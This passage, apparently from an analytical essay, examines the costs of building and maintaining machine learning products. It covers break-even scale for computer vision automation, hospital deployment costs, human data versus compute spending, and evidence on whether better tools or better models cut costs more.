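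Other work requires decisions that someone must answer for. In the four health systems that tested Epic's new model, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100. Software can calculate that threshold from each hospital's records, but the hospital has to decide whether 60% is the right target, based on how many alerts its nurses can handle and how many missed cases it will accept. It also has to decide who goes to the bedside when an alert sounds.

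## Cost accounts of whole projects

Computing logs, time surveys and labelling experiments each cover part of the cost of a machine learning product, in different units. A cost account converts everything to dollars, so readers can compare labelling with engineering, and both with the wages the product saves. Usable accounts are rare. Thompson, Fleming and colleagues studied 35 projects at IBM's clients for *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* (2024) and found enough detail to use in only 14.

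### The terms of the calculation

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked when a US firm would save money by using computer vision for a task its workers do by eye. They assumed the firm starts from a pre-trained model, fine-tunes it for one task until it is as accurate as a worker, and uses it for five years. Under these assumptions, the firm has five kinds of cost.

| Cost | What it pays for | How the study prices it |
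|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Building the system, then maintaining it | The same for every task |
| Data | Collecting and labelling pictures | $0 to $31.25 a picture, with more pictures for higher accuracy |
| Training | Computing to fine-tune the model | $0.34 for an hour on a graphics processor |
| Running | Computing to do the task | At most one processor hour for each hour of human work replaced |
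| Retraining | New data and computing to counter drift | Once a year, at the full price of the first round |

Let *B* be the cost of building the system, *M* its yearly maintenance, *D* the data, *T* the training and *R* a year's running. With one retraining a year, the total over five years is:

*B* + *D* + *T* + the sum, for *t* = 0 to 4, of (*M* + *D*) / 1.05ᵗ + (*R* + *T*) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ

The 1.05 represents a discount rate of 5% a year, because money spent later costs a firm less today. The 1.22 allows for computing getting cheaper by about a fifth each year. The model makes no such allowance for engineering and data, so it treats the cost of human work as fixed.

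### Five years of engineering

The engineering figures come from a single IBM project, which forecast demand for a client and did not involve images. It cost $1,765,000 to build over six months and $242,840 a year to maintain. At a 5% discount rate, five yearly maintenance payments, with the first due immediately, are worth 1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³ + 1/1.05⁴ = 4.55 times one payment, or $1.10 million.

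Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" case, in which data and computing are free and two engineers do all the work.

| Case | Build | Maintain, per year | Five-year engineering cost | Maintenance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $1,765,000 | $242,840 | $2.87 million | 38% |
| Bare-bones | $165,000 | $122,840 | $0.72 million | 77% |

Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning systems are cheap to build and expensive to maintain. In the base case, maintenance costs would take more than seven years to exceed the cost of building, even without discounting. In the bare-bones case, they would exceed it during the second year. Maintenance makes up most of the cost when building is cheap, so its share should rise as ready-made models spare teams much of the building work.

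Hired specialists account for most of the base-case cost. The project used six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each, who made up 82% of the building cost. The client's own engineers cost $16,666 a month. At that rate the same team would have cost about $925,000. This supports the Stanford group's complaint that machine learning takes scarce and costly experts. But the account lists people by employer, not by task, so it doesn't show how their time was divided between the model, data and deployment.

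Engineering prices also vary widely. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) describes a team of Purdue undergraduates who rebuilt seven published vision models. Google now uses the rebuilt models in production. The work cost about $105,000 ($40,000 for wages and $65,000 for computing), or $15,000 a model. The wages understate the labour, because some student leaders did the work as their senior thesis instead of for pay, and Google engineers supervised the team every week. The students delivered only models, and Google presumably paid separately to connect them to live data and keep them running.

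### How many workers a system has to replace

The minimum viable scale is the amount of work at which an automated system becomes as cheap per task as human labour. Below that scale, the fixed costs are spread over too few tasks. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery whose five bakers check by eye that their ingredients haven't gone off. Checking takes about 6% of a baker's time, and a baker earns $48,000 a year, so automating the checks would save $2,880 per baker per year.

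That saving is worth about $13,100 per baker over five years at the same discount rate. Engineering alone costs $2.87 million, so a bakery would need roughly 220 bakers to break even, or 55 in the bare-bones case. The five-baker bakery would save about $65,000, or about 2% of the engineering cost.

These break-even numbers include only wages. The study's full formula adds benefits and other employment costs, which bring the total to 1.449 times wages. With those included, the bakery needs about 150 bakers, or 38. Data costs raise the numbers again, while running costs add little, at most $48 per baker per year.

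The result depends heavily on how much of someone's job the task fills. Suppose a carpet mill employs inspectors who earn the same as the bakers but only look for faults. Each inspector costs the mill about $316,000 over five years, so a system that replaced ten of them would cover its engineering cost, and in the bare-bones case replacing three would be enough. Even with the same engineers, tools and model, the system would be a good investment for the mill and a very bad one for the bakery.

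A tool that halved the engineering cost would halve the number of bakers needed to break even, from 220 to 110. Forty-four small bakeries sharing one system would break even without the tool. The Stanford group's comparison with databases relied on this kind of sharing, since one company writes a database and thousands of others use it.

### The price of higher accuracy

Data costs depend on how accurate the system has to be. Svanberg and colleagues surveyed people who knew each job and asked what error rate would get a worker taken off the task. They received nine answers per task on average. They then turned each accuracy level into a number of labelled pictures, using a formula that Thompson and colleagues had fitted to past projects. For a pre-trained model that sorts pictures into categories, it is:

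log₁₀(error) = −0.813 − 0.123 × log₁₀(pictures) + 0.609 × difficulty

Difficulty runs from near 0, for a choice between two categories, to 1, for sorting pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The error falls in proportion to the number of pictures raised to the power −0.123, so halving it takes 2 to the power 1/0.123, or about 280, times as many pictures. The version that Svanberg and colleagues printed rounds the exponent to 0.12, which makes it about 320 times.

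The unrounded formula gives the amounts below for a fault detector that chooses between "sound" and "faulty", with equal numbers of each. The costs include yearly retraining and assume that a picture and its label cost 32 cents together, the study's figure for when both are cheap to get.

| Error allowed | Labelled pictures | Data cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | $185 |
| 5% | 29,000 | $52,000 |
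| 2.5% | 8.2 million | $14.5 million |

At an error rate of 5%, data costs little compared with the $2.87 million for engineering, but at 2.5% it costs five times as much as the engineering. Computing remains cheap by comparison. By the study's formula, one round of fine-tuning on 29,000 pictures costs about four cents. That figure is too low, because an image network uses most of its connections many times on each picture, but even a hundred times as much would be only a few dollars.

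The steepness of this curve limits how much cheaper labelling can improve accuracy. If a tool made labels ten times cheaper, the mill could buy ten times as many for the same money, but by the formula its error would fall only from 5% to about 3.8%. Researchers testing weak supervision have reported roughly tenfold savings. Such savings greatly help a firm that needs 95% accuracy and already has a large labelling bill, but do little for one that needs 99%.

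The exponent is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues fitted it to 48 published results and eight IBM cases, and the margins of error on its two components are wide. If the true exponent were 0.10, halving the error would take about 1,000 times the data, and if it were 0.15, about 100 times. The bottom row of the table is an extrapolation because none of the cases had an accuracy above 95%. About 40% of the tasks in the later study need more than that.

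They also tested the formula on six further cases. In one, it predicted an error of 5% when the real error was 1%. The gap is only four percentage points, but the formula is so steep that this corresponds to a difference of several hundred thousand times in the data required. In another case the model got 45% of its answers wrong. The paper lists the prediction as 1%, though its own equation gives about 10%, so the printed figure looks like a mistake. Both figures are far below the real error. The formula is reasonable evidence that accuracy gets expensive quickly, but it is not a reliable guide to what a particular project will cost.

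A pre-trained model needs less additional data to reduce its error. In the same regression, models trained from scratch have an exponent of only 0.070, so halving their error takes about 20,000 times as much data, compared with 280 times for a pre-trained model. Thompson and colleagues warn that they had too little data to estimate the cost of training from scratch properly, but the direction of the result agrees with the labelling experiments, in which better pre-trained models learned more from the same labels.

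### What US firms would find worth automating

Svanberg and colleagues applied the model to 414 tasks that US workers do by eye. They used official figures for wages and firm sizes, and estimated how many people in each firm do each task. If each firm built its own system, only 23% of the wages paid for these tasks would be for work that is cost-effective to automate. That is about 0.4% of all US wages, since these tasks make up 1.6%.

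They then changed the cost assumptions one at a time, cutting engineering costs by 80%, halving the price of data, extending the system's life to ten years and dropping retraining. No single change raised the share from 23% to more than 33%. In the bare-bones case it reached 49%. Engineering is no cheaper there than in the test with the 80% cut, and computing costs are trivial in this model, so most of the extra gain probably comes from free data. This fits the Stanford group's emphasis on data.

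Even if data and computing were free and two engineers could do everything, half the work would stay with people, because most firms are too small to automate it profitably. The median employee works in a firm that could profitably automate almost none of its visual tasks, and a firm of 5,000 could automate less than a tenth of them. Some tasks would not be worth automating even with a system that cost $1,000.

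Falling costs therefore take a long time to increase adoption. If the cost of a system fell by 20% a year, the $2.87 million engineering bill would be about $33,000 after two decades, but the study concludes that adoption would still take decades. If costs fell by 10% a year, firms would still be automating less than half of this work in 2042. At 50% a year, firms would have reached half in 2026.

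These forecasts assume that costs decline smoothly and that each task needs its own fine-tuned model. Svanberg and colleagues gave two reasons to expect tasks to keep needing their own models: progress in foundation models might slow, which has not happened, and firms keep the necessary pictures to themselves. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside developer would have had labelled pictures of those parts. That obstacle is weaker now, since a firm can show a current model its catalogue along with the customer's photograph.

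When a ready-made model is accurate enough with instructions and a few examples, the data and training costs almost disappear at once. Better models have already put such tasks in the bare-bones case, whatever the yearly rate of decline. Software for deployment and monitoring would cut the remaining costs.

### Automating part of a task

An automated system doesn't have to match a worker to be useful. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, models firms that choose how accurate a system to buy and have people do the rest of the work. Because the last few points of accuracy are so expensive, a firm may do better without them.

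Li and colleagues' model uses uncertainty to convert accuracy into saved time. If a roll of carpet is as likely to be faulty as sound, an inspector starts with an uncertainty of 0.69 in the model's units, which is the natural logarithm of 2. If a competent inspection reduces this to 0.10 and a fault detector on its own reduces it to 0.20, the detector achieves (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.69 − 0.10), or 83%, of the inspection's reduction in uncertainty. The model then assumes that the detector saves 83% of the inspector's time.

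To find what accuracy costs, one study fine-tuned an image model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. On a task with two categories, a small system could replace 80% of the visual work. Raising that share to 91% took four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times larger. On a task with 500 categories, the same increases in data, training and model size raised the share from 35% to 75%.

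At the level of single firms, the work worth automating made up 10.8% of the pay for visual work, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because only the largest can afford the fixed costs.

The fall from 23% to about 11% must come from other changes, because giving firms an extra option cannot make automation less attractive. Li and colleagues updated the engineering cost to 2024 prices, which raised it to $3.49 million over five years. They assumed six retrainings a year instead of one and eight human judgements for each label, and counted only the part of each task that depends on sight. Both studies still take their engineering cost from the same IBM forecasting project. If that project was unusually expensive, both understate how much is worth automating.

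The estimated saving from partial automation may be too high. Li and colleagues support the link between uncertainty and time with psychology experiments, including work from the 1950s showing that people take longer to react when they have more options, but inspecting a carpet is very different from pressing one of several buttons. An inspector who has to unroll every carpet to check the detector's uncertain results still spends much of the original time, regardless of how much uncertainty remains. The same problem applies to AI agents, because users still have to read their answers.

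### One system for many firms

Both studies find that far more work is worth automating when firms share a system. Svanberg and colleagues found that 88% of visual work would be worth automating if one system did each task for the whole US economy, compared with 23% if each firm built its own. Li and colleagues got 99.6%, compared with 10.8%. Sharing within an industry group, such as all the firms in one branch of manufacturing, was enough to reach 96.7%.

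Almost all of the automation in the economy-wide case was full automation. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' conclusion that firms will often end up with partial automation in the long run. In their results, partial automation dominates when each firm has to pay for its own system, but nearly disappears once a system has enough users to pay for the last few points of accuracy.

Scale is therefore an alternative to both tools and models as an explanation of high costs. Svanberg and colleagues found that sharing a system between firms had a larger effect than any change in costs they tried for single firms. The hope in the 2017 paper was that a medical laboratory or a business group could build its own production system. By these figures, most such groups would do better to rent one, even if they had excellent tools, because they don't have enough work to justify building it.

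Both estimates leave out the costs of sharing. A supplier has to find customers and persuade them to hand over work they have always done themselves. Customers may refuse to share the pictures the supplier needs for training. The system also has to work with every customer's cameras, lighting and materials. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* separates the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for one use. Customers can split the cost of training, but each has to pay for its own customisation.

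Better models and better tools both make sharing across factories easier. A model that works on an unfamiliar factory's pictures without new labels needs less customising, and software that connects it to each factory's equipment makes the remaining customising cheaper. The two cost models treat customising as a fixed charge, so they can't be used to work out whether better models or better tools would save more.

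### What hospitals pay

Hospitals are one example of organisations that each pay the same fixed cost separately. *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017) describes software that searches patient records for people with chronic kidney disease who are at high risk and should see a specialist. Validating the software and fitting it into the clinic's routine cost $217,138.

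Sendak and colleagues estimated that repeating this work at every group of hospitals in the United States would cost $38.8 million, about 179 times the cost of doing it once. They blamed electronic record systems, which don't let hospitals reuse one another's work. This supports the Stanford group's view well, because the money went on checking and integration, and a common standard for records could remove much of the duplication. The cost of the single project, about $217,000, does not include maintenance, and it comes from one application, so other tools could cost much more or less. It is close to the $165,000 that the bare-bones case allows for building a system.

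The cost models recommend sharing one model across hospitals, but this can hurt accuracy. Epic's first sepsis model was shared in this way and did badly in Michigan. The second version is more accurate, but it is trained on each hospital's own data, which requires some local work again.

A hospital also has to pay to find out whether a model is worth using. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care evaluates proposals for fair, useful and reliable models (FURM). For each proposal, the team reviews the ethics, simulates how many patients would benefit given how many the staff can treat, projects the finances, checks that the computer systems can support the model and plans the monitoring. Of the first six proposals the paper reports on, two moved to planning and implementation.

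The four that did not move on still used staff time, and a hospital has to recover that cost from the ones that succeed. Better tools could make such an assessment quicker, and a better model would help where accuracy was the obstacle, but a hospital with too few nurses to act on the alerts would gain little from either.

Records of actual returns are harder to find than forecasts. Sahni and colleagues estimated that AI could save US health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year. In a reply titled *Comment*, Sendak, Gulamali and Balu wrote that few economic analyses demonstrate a successful return on investment. Hospitals that want to compare a tool's cost with its benefit therefore have mostly cost data.

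### Human data and computing at the frontier

Companies that train the largest models have so many users that the fixed cost per user is small. Their accounts can still show which part of the work costs the most, and two estimates from 2025 suggest it is human data.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, examined 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated what it would cost to pay people to write each model's training text from scratch. Even at very low wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the computing used to train the model. The estimate measures the labour that went into the text, which developers mostly didn't pay for. It is therefore relevant to what they might owe writers, but is a poor guide to their budgets.

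In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025), Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, used the revenues of labelling companies to estimate what developers pay for labels, and compared this with the cost of the computing needed to train leading models. He estimated that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much in 2024. These labels are often long pieces of expert work, such as a solved programming problem with tests, and they cost far more than simple image labels.

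Whether human data costs more than computing depends on which computing is counted. Before the final training run, a developer runs many experiments to work out how to train the model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went on the final training of models it released. Reuters reported that the two largest labelling companies, Surge AI and Scale AI, had revenues that year of more than $1 billion and $870 million, from all their customers together. Human data costs more than the final training runs but, at least for OpenAI in 2024, much less than all the experiments.

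Those experiments are modelling work, so the frontier companies look like an exception to the Stanford group's claim that most of the effort goes into other work. But a customer that rents a finished model from them pays a small share of the cost of the experiments and expert labels through the price of each request, and pays in full for its own evaluation set, integration and staff to check the answers.

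## Before and after: better tools compared with better models

Since 2017, companies have built many of the tools that Bailis and colleagues asked for, and models have improved enormously. This allows a rough test of claim (c), that better tools would cut the cost of machine learning products more than better models would. An ideal test would run the same project with each combination of old or new tools and old or new models, and count the hours each took. The published comparisons fall well short of that because most change several things at once or measure something other than cost.

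### What Google and Apple measured

In the same year as the Stanford paper, Baylor, Breck and colleagues (2017) described Google's toolkit for building pipelines in *TFX*. They reported that the platform had cut the time to bring a model into production from months to weeks, but listed no projects or dates. The time saving is plausible because teams had been writing their own glue code for the same jobs, but the only source for its size is the engineers who built the platform.

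The other headline result, a 2% rise in app installs at the Google Play store, comes from an A/B test of a single repair. The store's ranking model had learned from several inputs that were always present in the training data. When engineers used TFX to compare that data with the logs of live requests from the same day, they found that these inputs were always missing in live use, a fault called training-serving skew. Removing the skew raised installs from the store's main page by 2%. The test did not measure the effect of moving to TFX, which could be larger or smaller. It also measured extra value rather than lower cost, though for a store with over a billion active users, that value may well exceed what the platform cost to build.

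Some gains could not have come from a better model. When a server loaded a new version of one model, the slowest one in a thousand requests took 500 to 1,500 milliseconds. Giving the loading work its own share of the processor cut this to 75 to 150 milliseconds.

Better tools save money only if teams use them. TFX can test a new model against the one in use and block the new one if it is worse, but no product team asked for this check, and few turned it on after hearing what it did. The check took extra configuration and computing, and teams couldn't see the failures it prevented. They became keen on it only after a failure it would have caught. Baylor and colleagues therefore planned to turn it on by default, but Xin and colleagues later found that only about half of Google's pipelines had checks that block a bad release.

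Apple's Overton is probably the closest system to what the Stanford paper proposed, and Ré worked on both. *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system whose users write no model code. To build a product that answers questions such as how tall the president is, an engineer writes one file that declares the inputs and the tasks, which include finding the names in the question, recognising that the person wants a height and working out whose. A second file holds the examples, with labels from people, rules and other sources that may contradict each other. Overton estimates how far to trust each source, as Snorkel does, then chooses a type of model, trains it and packages it for live use. The engineers spend their time watching accuracy on the kinds of question they care about and improving the labels for those questions.

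Ré and colleagues compared four products with the systems that Overton replaced.

| Team's resources | Reduction in errors | Share of labels from weak supervision |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 80% |
| Medium | 82% | 96% |
| Medium | 72% | 98% |
| Low | 40% | 99% |

These are large improvements in working products, but the model changed along with the tools. The old systems were mostly neural networks combined with hand-written rules, whereas Overton trains one network to do all the tasks at once. Ré and colleagues called this modelling technique critical to the result, so the tools don't explain all of the improvement. The figures also measure errors rather than hours of work. Ré and colleagues wrote that a small team could now do the work of several larger ones, and Molino and Ré later wrote that the engineering team had shrunk substantially, but neither paper gives a headcount.

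The Overton paper also compares a data tool with a better model. Ré and colleagues trained models for three live tasks with and without BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. In almost every case BERT changed accuracy by less than 2%. Increasing the training examples from about 30,000 to 1 million, most of them labelled by weak supervision, improved two of the tasks by more than 12% and the third by 5%. In 2019, a large supply of cheap labels improved Apple's results more than BERT did, and BERT was also slower and needed more memory.

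In that contest, BERT helped with one of the tasks when there were few training examples, but the advantage disappeared as examples were added. Pre-trained models help most when a team has few labels, and few companies have as many as Apple. BERT is also small and weak by the standards of 2026, which is another reason to think the answer would be different today.

### Controlled tests of smaller tools

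A feature store is a central system for storing, finding and reusing the inputs to models. *Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (2023), from the group that builds Microsoft's version, gives the example of predicting which customers will leave, using inputs such as each customer's total transactions over 30 days. The paper lists benefits, such as teams not having to calculate the same input twice, but it describes a design and does not measure any savings.

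*FeatInsight* (2025) gives a figure for the work saved by a feature store, reported by its own developers. At the online shop Vipshop, where 720 million order records change every day, the work of taking a new input from idea to live use fell to five person-days, which the developers call an improvement of over 60%. They don't define the percentage, so the work may have taken about 12.5 person-days before, if it shrank by 60%, or about 8, if each day now achieves 60% more. The more important saving may be in checking that live inputs match the training inputs, which the developers say can take several months or even a year without a system like theirs to help automate it.

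Experiment trackers are programs that record which data, settings and code produced each version of a model. Idowu, Osman and colleagues (2024) ran what they called the first controlled experiment on these tools, reported in *Machine learning experiment management tools*. Fifteen student developers did typical modelling tasks with Neptune (which has a graphical dashboard), with DVC (which takes typed commands) and with no tracker. They then answered factual questions about the models they had built.

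| | Neptune | DVC | No tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 98% | 96% | 84% |
| Attempted questions answered wrongly | 7% | 29% | 48% |
| Average time | 1.62 hours | 1.50 hours | 1.33 hours |

Neptune clearly reduced mistakes. The difference between DVC and no tracker could be chance, so the result supports one tool rather than trackers in general. The times can't be compared fairly because only 6 of the 15 students finished every task without a tracker. The students also answered the questions soon after doing the work, when memory and notes still help, so the benefit could be larger for a team reconstructing a model months later. Estimating the money saved would require knowing how often a team has to answer such questions and what a wrong answer costs.

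The best-designed experiment tested automated model building, in which software prepares the data, chooses an algorithm and tunes its settings. In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 30 professional data scientists to use an automated system or write code as usual. Everyone had up to 30 minutes to predict heart disease from the records of 303 patients. The automated system produced eight models in about 4 minutes. People writing code took 15 minutes on average to produce their first model, including more than 9 minutes preparing the data.

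Seven of the 15 people writing code made a serious mistake, such as testing a model on the examples it had trained on, while nobody using the automated system did. The automated group's final models had an area under the curve of 0.919, compared with 0.899 for the eight people writing code who made no such mistake. With so few patients, that small gap might not hold up on new ones, so the drop in mistakes is the more important finding.

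The automated group still used 29 of the 30 minutes. They spent nearly 10 minutes studying the ranking of the models and another 4 looking into individual ones. Afterwards they rated their confidence in deploying their model at 2.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the people who had written their own. The software saved them time on building, but they spent that time on checking. Teams running AI agents report the same shift.

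Wang and colleagues built the system they tested, supplied data that needed little cleaning and did not ask anyone to deploy a model. Automated model building also fits the Stanford claim awkwardly, because although it is a tool, it mainly removes modelling work. Molino and Ré warned that the search for a slightly better model can cost more than the improvement is worth.

Together these two experiments involved 45 people, and neither covered labelling, deployment or monitoring. Evidence from whole organisations is broader but weaker. *ML DevOps Adoption in Practice* (2025) compared measures such as release frequency, error rates and running costs before and after organisations adopted standard deployment practices, relying partly on the organisations' own reports. This design makes it hard to separate the effect of the practices from that of new staff, growing experience or better models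 arriving in the same year. In *Professional Insights into Benefits and Limitations of Implementing MLOps Principles* (2024), practitioners mostly agreed that such practices made releases quicker and more frequent. They added that a structured pipeline may not be worth building for a product that rarely changes, such as a mill's fault detector that is updated twice a year.

Shared platforms also have drawbacks. Molino and Ré describe companies whose platform team becomes a gatekeeper, because a new method that doesn't fit the platform is extremely hard to put into production. A similar problem may explain why 17 of the 20 agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed wrote their own code instead of using a ready-made framework. The teams said that frameworks did not fit their companies' systems, that the core of an agent is simple to write, and that security rules prevented them from using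 some outside software. Two of the interviewed teams had started with a framework and abandoned it. Frameworks were more popular in the accompanying survey, where 61% used one.

### A text classifier with and without a foundation model

Suppose a carpet mill wants to sort customers' complaints into 20 types, such as stains, loose threads and late delivery. With the older method, staff agree on the types and label 20,000 past complaints. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 167 hours. An engineer trains a model on them, tests it and connects it to the complaints system. Staff check the answers the model is unsure about. If the mill later splits one type into two, someone has to relabel the affected complaints and retrain the model.

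With a foundation model, the team writes a page of instructions that describes each type of complaint in a sentence or two and asks for one type per complaint. The team needs no training labels, but it still needs an evaluation set, perhaps 1,000 complaints that two people have labelled independently. It runs the model on half of these, reads the mistakes and adds clarifications to the instructions, for example that a carpet darker than the sample counts as "wrong colour" and not as "stain". After several rounds the instructions probably fit those 500 complaints better than they would fit new ones, so the team takes its final measurement on the other half.

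The evaluation set can't shrink much. If the model gets 90% of 500 complaints right, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. With 20 types, there are only 25 examples of each on average, and the margin for a single type is about 12 points. A mill that cares about a rare type, such as rashes from carpets, has to find and label more examples of it. Splitting a type in two becomes much easier, because it takes a new sentence in the instructions and some new test examples.

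The hours below are invented, apart from the labelling time worked out above, but they show how the costs move.

| Work | Trained model | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the types | 40 | 40 |
| Training labels | 167 | 0 |
| Evaluation set | 20 | 20 |
| Training the model, or writing instructions | 80 | 20 |
| Connecting it to the complaints system | 160 | 160 |
| Checking doubtful answers, first year | 200 | 100 |
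| Retraining, or moving to new versions, first year | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 767 | 380 |

The better model saves 387 hours. Only 60 of them come from modelling, and the other 327 come from work that the Stanford group hoped tools would cut. To save as many hours, tools would have had to remove 56% of all the work outside modelling in the original project. Work outside modelling still takes up 95% of the remaining hours, up from 90%. The better model therefore deserves credit for the savings, even though modelling was never most of the work.

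Labels are the best-measured part of this saving, through the experiments by Zhu and colleagues on pre-trained models and by Gilardi and colleagues on ChatGPT. Neither study timed a whole project, so the sizes in the rest of the table are guesses, though the direction fits what teams do. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used ready-made models without further training, and two said these models already met their needs. Five fine-tuned models, three of them only for clients with enough data to justify the cost.

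### When the model changes underneath the product

The foundation model brings one new expense, which arises when its provider replaces it. Suppose the mill's provider releases a new version that corrects 45 errors on the 1,000 evaluation complaints but makes 20 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5%. But if most of the new errors are on complaints about late deliveries, and another program automatically sends refunds for late deliveries, customers stop receiving money they are owed. Xu and Wu found this pattern in real upgrades of OpenAI's models.

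An evaluation set lets a team catch this quickly. The mill reruns its 1,000 complaints and reads the 65 answers that changed between right and wrong, which takes about half an hour. A team without an evaluation set, like most of the interviewed agent teams, has to read a sample of live answers or wait for customers to notice. The mill's labels are therefore still useful each time the provider changes the model, even though the mill no longer needs them for training.

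Kim's study of retired models showed that fine-tuning makes upgrades much more expensive. Even without fine-tuning, a team may have to run the old model alongside the new one, as one of the interviewed agent teams did, which doubles part of the upkeep. The team might avoid this with better testing tools or with a new model that follows the same instructions more consistently.

The work of upgrading also limits how much a provider's better models lower its customers' costs. Upgrading is worthwhile only if it saves more than the switch costs, so a company with a small product may sensibly stay on an old version until the provider shuts it down.

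### Automating the engineering itself

If work outside the model makes up most of the remaining cost, the obvious next step is to have a model do that work. Coding tools now write much of the software that connects a model to a business, and researchers have measured how much these tools increase software output.

The earliest assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave randomly selected developers such an assistant. Among 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks. The margin of error is wide, from about 6% to 46%, but the assistant is the likely cause of the increase because access was random.

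Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of coding tools. They compared developers before and after they started using a tool with similar developers. They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved batches of changes. Automatic completion raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

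Much less of the extra work reached users. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the developers started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. The release figures probably differ because the 30% adds up the effects of all the generations of tools. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use.

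They explain this by weak links. Software has to pass through a chain of steps, some of which still depend on people, and the slowest steps limit the whole. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. A simple version of the standard formula shows what that number implies. Let *A* be the amount of work AI does and *H* the amount people do, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight. Output is then:

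(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If *A* rises 180% to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Doubling *A* from there raises output by another 1.3%, and even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26% in total. With *A* at 2.8, a 10% increase in *H* raises output by 9.5%. The equal weights are an assumption, and a larger weight on AI work would raise the 26% limit. Whatever the weights, though, a low elasticity means that most of the further gain has to come from the work people still do by hand.

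Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Developers may be packing more into each release. They may also adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy project, which would inflate the rise in commits and which matching similar developers can't fully rule out. App use may be flat because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. The study also covers software in general, and the gap could easily be wider for machine learning products, which have extra steps that rely on people, such as building evaluation sets and reading doubtful answers.

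### When checking overtakes mistakes

How much a better model can save depends on how often the current model's work fails. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings in which experienced workers judged AI models' answers to written tasks from their own occupations. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of answers good enough to use without edits rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to just over 70% in late 2025.

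Suppose checking a model's answer takes 15 minutes and a person redoes each failed task from scratch in 90 minutes. At a failure rate of 40%, each task takes an average of 15 + 0.4 × 90 = 51 minutes of human time, and at 30% it takes 42. At the 30% rate, a better model that halves the failures saves 13.5 minutes per task, while a better tool that halves the checking time saves 7.5. The two save the same amount of time when the failure rate is 15/90, or about 17%. Below that, faster checking saves more.

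Mertens and colleagues estimated that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace it would drop from 30% to reach 17% between mid-2027 and early 2028, though progress may have sped up since their data ended. The crossing point comes sooner for answers that need only light edits, because each failure then costs less to fix than the whole task would cost to redo. Where checking is hard, as with a long insurance file, the crossing point may already have passed. Claim (c) can therefore be false for a product today and true two years later, even if the tools don't change.

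The comparison also becomes harder as models start writing the tools. If a coding agent connects the mill's classifier to its complaints system in a day instead of a month, it cuts the integration work that the Stanford group wanted tools to reduce. The mill would record the saving as cheaper engineering, but it would come from a better model, so it belongs to *s*, the share of other work that better models remove, rather than *t*, the share that better tools remove. The same agent could write the tests that catch a bad upgrade, although someone at the mill would still have to decide which complaints count as late deliveries.
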